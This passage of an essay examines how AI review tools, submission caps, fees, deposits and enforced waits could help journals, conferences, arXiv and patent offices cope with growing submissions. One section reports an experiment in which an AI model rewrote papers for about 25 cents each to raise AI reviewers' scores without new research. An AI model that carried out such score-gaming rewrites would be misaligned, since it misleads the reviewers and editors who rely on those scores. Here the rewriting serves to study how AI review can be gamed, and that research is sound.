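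Software can still check some things about an ordinary research paper. Hullman divides these checks into two kinds. Integrity filtering tests whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example by checking whether its references exist or whether the authors' code and data produce the reported numbers. Epistemic filtering is meant to measure how good the science is, perhaps by assessing whether the result holds up in repeat studies.

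Reviewers often miss problems that an integrity check would find. About one in 20 papers accepted by NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that probably didn't exist, according to research that Naito cites. Software can look up a reference in seconds. Failing this check is a good reason to send a paper back, whoever wrote it, though passing is weak evidence of quality because a careless author can pass by citing real papers without reading them.

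Hullman thinks researchers who build AI review tools often go from checking integrity to making claims about quality. Of the 40 recent papers she collected on AI and scientific evaluation, 23 explicitly linked something AI can detect to the quality of research. These signals included whether rerunning the code gives the same results, whether the authors published their analysis plan in advance, whether the results are statistically significant and whether the work is new. The papers often cite the science reform movement as if it had shown that such signals identify good research, which Hullman disputes.

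Replication can fail even when an effect is real, if the repeat study is too small or measures the effect badly. A false result can also replicate every time if the repeats share its flaw. For example, if the answers to a test leaked into an AI model's training data, the model will beat its rivals whenever anyone runs the test. Each repeat will seem to strengthen the mistaken conclusion that the model is more capable.

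Another proposed filter is to analyze the same data in every reasonable way and count how often the results support the claim. The share of analyses that support a claim isn't the probability that it is true, because somebody chose which analyses to include, so they aren't a random sample. Suppose eight of ten analyses support a claim. If a critic adds ten near-copies of one of the two that failed, the share drops from 80% to 40%, although nobody has learned anything about the claim. AI makes it easy to run huge numbers of analyses, and one proposal that Hullman discusses would raise the number of checks in an economics paper from about 50 to about 7,000.

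Her distinction also helps when one signal has two uses. Some researchers publish an analysis plan before they collect their data. Using AI to compare their paper with the plan would be an integrity check. Human reviewers seldom make this comparison. In a study of 201 articles that Hullman cites, only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the plan. Ranking a paper lower because it has no plan would be a quality filter, and would penalize exploratory work in which researchers couldn't have known in advance what to look for.

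### AI reviewers at ICLR 2026

AI models can also write complete reviews, so an editor could consider every paper's content, rather than its author's name, before deciding which ones people should read. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used the 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 to test how well such reviews work. A detector had labeled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-written, but Saha and colleagues doubt that figure.

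These AI reviews resembled one another slightly more than the other reviews did, even across different papers. The difference was larger when Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 of the papers from scratch. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88 and human reviews averaged 0.81. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

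The scores are more revealing than the wording. AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. The AI reviewers evidently agree about something that people either don't notice or don't value. It could be a shared mistake, as Baumann and colleagues think likely, or a merit that human reviewers miss. To find out, someone would need to know which papers are actually good.

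Baumann and colleagues compared the scores with the conference's decisions. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This isn't a fair test of who judges better, because the human scores helped determine which papers got in. The human averages also probably drew on more reviews per paper.

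Human reviewers are not very reliable either. Experiments at NeurIPS suggest that about half of accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. Baumann and colleagues reply that people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when an editor combines several reviews. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their reviews cancels out fewer of them.

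This is a good argument against replacing a whole panel with AI, but a weaker one against adding a single AI review to one. When the AAAI conference did that in 2026, survey participants preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But they also thought the AI reviews made too much of minor issues and were more likely to contain technical errors of their own.

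### Must an AI reviewer be impossible to game?

Authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving their research. Baumann and colleagues gave an AI model each of the 60 papers with its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper without new experiments. The rewrites cost about 25 cents each and raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. They also made the papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues argue that AI shouldn't produce reviews until it resists this kind of gaming and preserves the variety of human opinion, and that meeting these conditions still wouldn't be enough.

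Hullman replies that no AI reviewer can meet the first condition, because scientific quality doesn't reduce to a short list of features that software can detect. Any reviewer that relies on such features gives authors something to aim at besides quality. She wants developers to state what their tool detects, what it is supposed to indicate and which decision it should inform, and to explain when the tool will mislead reviewers and how authors are likely to respond. She thinks leaving the final decision to people isn't enough, because they tend to rely too heavily on a tool's flags.

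Hullman is right that any score that affects decisions will attract gaming, but some scores are much harder to game than others. If an automatic rewrite can raise a score for 25 cents, that score is about as easy to game as any. A conference could reasonably refuse to use a reviewer whose scores can be raised this way without requiring one that nobody can fool.

Better evidence may come from NeurIPS, which in 2026 is randomly assigning volunteers to review papers with no AI help, open-ended help or structured help. Senior reviewers then judge the reviews without knowing which kind of help, if any, each reviewer had. The experiment should show which kind of review they prefer, but not which kind leads a conference to accept better papers.

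### An AI reader with a record

Medical researchers have tested an AI first reader more thoroughly. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet the full results of a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two read it.

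| | Two radiologists | AI-guided reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Reading workload, from interim results | 100% | 56% |

AI-guided reading caught more cancers with no more false alarms. A person still read every scan, and the software was used only to choose which scans got a second reading.

The researchers could measure this because they eventually learned which women had cancer. Further tests usually settle whether a suspected cancer is real, and a missed cancer often grows until a doctor finds it before the next screening. The detection rate is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or before the next one.

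The detection rate is an imperfect measure because screening also finds slow-growing cancers that would never have done harm, and finding more of those raises the rate without helping anyone. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings is a better test. It was 12% lower with AI, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-guided reading is no worse with 44% less work, and weaker evidence that it misses fewer cancers.

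Editors have no definitive test of a research paper's quality. Citations and acceptance decisions depend partly on the author's name and on fashion, so an AI reviewer that predicted them well might only be copying those biases. AI review is easier to check in software, because many faults in code eventually cause a failure or force someone to undo the change. A project could randomly assign changes to ordinary review or to review whose depth depends on an AI score, then count the faults found in each group over the next year.

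Even then, a project would have to keep repeating its trial because, unlike tumors, the people and AI models that send it code would learn how the software works and adapt to it.

### Two papers a month

An institution can limit how many outputs it takes in, rather than check them faster. In October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. The limit applies to everyone, so moderators don't have to decide who is trustworthy or which papers AI wrote. Submissions still rose to a record that month.

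We can't tell from one month what would have happened without the cap, but a cap might do little. Suppose 24,000 people send one paper a month, 4,000 send two and 2,000 send four, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two per person removes 4,000 papers, or 10%. If submissions otherwise keep growing by 40% a year, the total is back at 40,000 in less than four months.

Like curl's limit on pull requests, the cap stops one prolific person but not a hundred new ones. It also delays researchers who finish three good papers at once, though a month's wait is a fairly small burden. Jessica Hullman notes that the machine-learning journal TMLR has also announced a quota for each author.

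Naito adds that a cap works only if the institution verifies identities, since people can otherwise open more accounts. So the institution still needs to know the source of each submission, but only to count submissions, not to judge them.

### Fees and deposits

Patent offices already charge more for applications that take longer to examine. A patent's claims define what it protects, and the European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the 35th. When it introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to research that Naito cites. Applications have grown longer for two decades under fee schedules that charge for extra claims but very little for length. Applicants do respond to fees, but partly by shifting the work to parts of the application that carry little or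 no fee.

A deposit is fairer than a fee to people who do good work. Suppose a valid bug report is worth $500 to the person who sends it, and the project asks for a $50 deposit, which it returns if the report is valid. If p is the chance that the report is valid, sending it brings an average gain of

500p − 50(1 − p)

This is positive if p is above about 9%. A nonrefundable $50 fee has nearly the same effect on who sends reports, because sending one then pays if p is above 10%. But someone whose reports are valid 90% of the time loses an average of $5 per report with the deposit and $50 with the fee.

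People still need to have $50 to spare and to trust the project to judge them fairly. The maintainers also have to review each report before deciding who gets the money back, so a deposit saves them time only by discouraging weak reports. Naito's main objection is that wealth varies far more than time does. A payment large enough to make a rich company hesitate would shut out many individuals.

### Making long submissions wait

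Naito's own proposal, Flow-by-Flow, charges people in time instead. Each submitter gets an allowance, and the institution gives each submission a score based on features that software can count, such as claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the median for that field to get x. The score is

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where the weights w reflect how much each feature adds to review time. If all the weights are 1, an application with twice the usual claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the usual claims but a fifth of the usual pages and references scores 10. Without the floor of 1 it would score only 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so an applicant could hide a huge number of claims behind a short text.

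Submissions within the allowance and below a score threshold go straight into the review queue. For any other submission, somebody has to wait at an office that checks their identity at the start and end of the wait. If the basic wait is two hours, a submission that scores eight times the threshold requires a 16-hour wait. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours each week, so extra submissions lengthen the queue instead of making reviewers read faster.

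Naito doesn't recommend this kind of waiting in practice. He uses it to show that an institution can slow submissions down without judging their content or taking up reviewers' time, and without letting people pay the institution instead of waiting or clear many submissions at once. The wait would mainly deter people who send many submissions with little hope for each one. Someone who stands to gain $10,000 and can hire a person to wait for $30 an hour would still find up to 333 hours of waiting worthwhile.

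### Three more years, on certain assumptions

Naito simulated an institution 100,000 times with different inputs to estimate how long Flow-by-Flow could delay demand exceeding capacity. Demand typically exceeded capacity in year five when the institution only strengthened its own reviewing, and in year eight when it used Flow-by-Flow. The median delay was three years, and half of the delays were between one and four years. The table shows the main inputs, none of which he estimated from a real institution that uses such a system.

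| Input | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| Share of review capacity in use at the start | 10–50% |
| Yearly growth in submissions without a limit | 10–27% |
| Yearly growth in review time per submission | 10–40% |
| Share of the load that the score removes at first | 50–95% |
| Years until applicants have learned to evade the score | 5–50 |

He also assumed that running the system would slow the hiring and training of reviewers, which counts against his proposal.

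Other assumptions are more favorable to it. The institution starts with at least half its review capacity unused, whereas curl's maintainers are already close to capacity. A limit on each submitter also keeps total submissions from more than doubling, though this could fail if new people keep arriving, as they can at arXiv.

The result depends most on how long the score works. If applicants learn to evade it within about six years, Flow-by-Flow does better than ordinary hiring in fewer than half of the simulations. Naito thinks they might manage it in one or two years, because an AI model can easily shorten a text while keeping its content. In that case, he would drop the score and keep the limits on submissions. If review time per submission doesn't grow, those limits alone prevent overload for all 30 years he simulated.

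### Who has to wait

Naito acknowledges the ethical problems with making people wait. People with disabilities, those who live far from an office and those in poor countries would find it hardest, while companies could pay others to wait for them. Identity checks create personal data that an institution has to protect. A legitimate inventor with a complicated invention might lose two working days, and the score might overstate how long the application takes to review. Some cases are too urgent to delay, and the law often guarantees a decision within a reasonable time. Naito suggests exemptions, a maximum wait and a filing date set at submission, but doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in any particular field.

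His best argument is that overloaded institutions don't offer equal access either. When reviewers can't keep up, they may judge applicants by affiliation or reputation, which hurts those who have neither. Nobody records this harm, whereas people can see a queue and complain about it.

But a queue only postpones the choice. In Naito's median simulation, half of the demand exceeds capacity by year ten even with Flow-by-Flow, compared with 82% without it. By year 20, more than 90% of the demand exceeds capacity either way. The institution then has to turn away most submissions or let the queue grow without end. Naito suggests quotas or lotteries. A lottery gives an unknown author the same chance as a famous one, but it ignores any evidence the source gives about quality. In the earlier example of an editor who could read half of 200 essays, choosing at random found 30 good ones, while choosing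 by source found 40.
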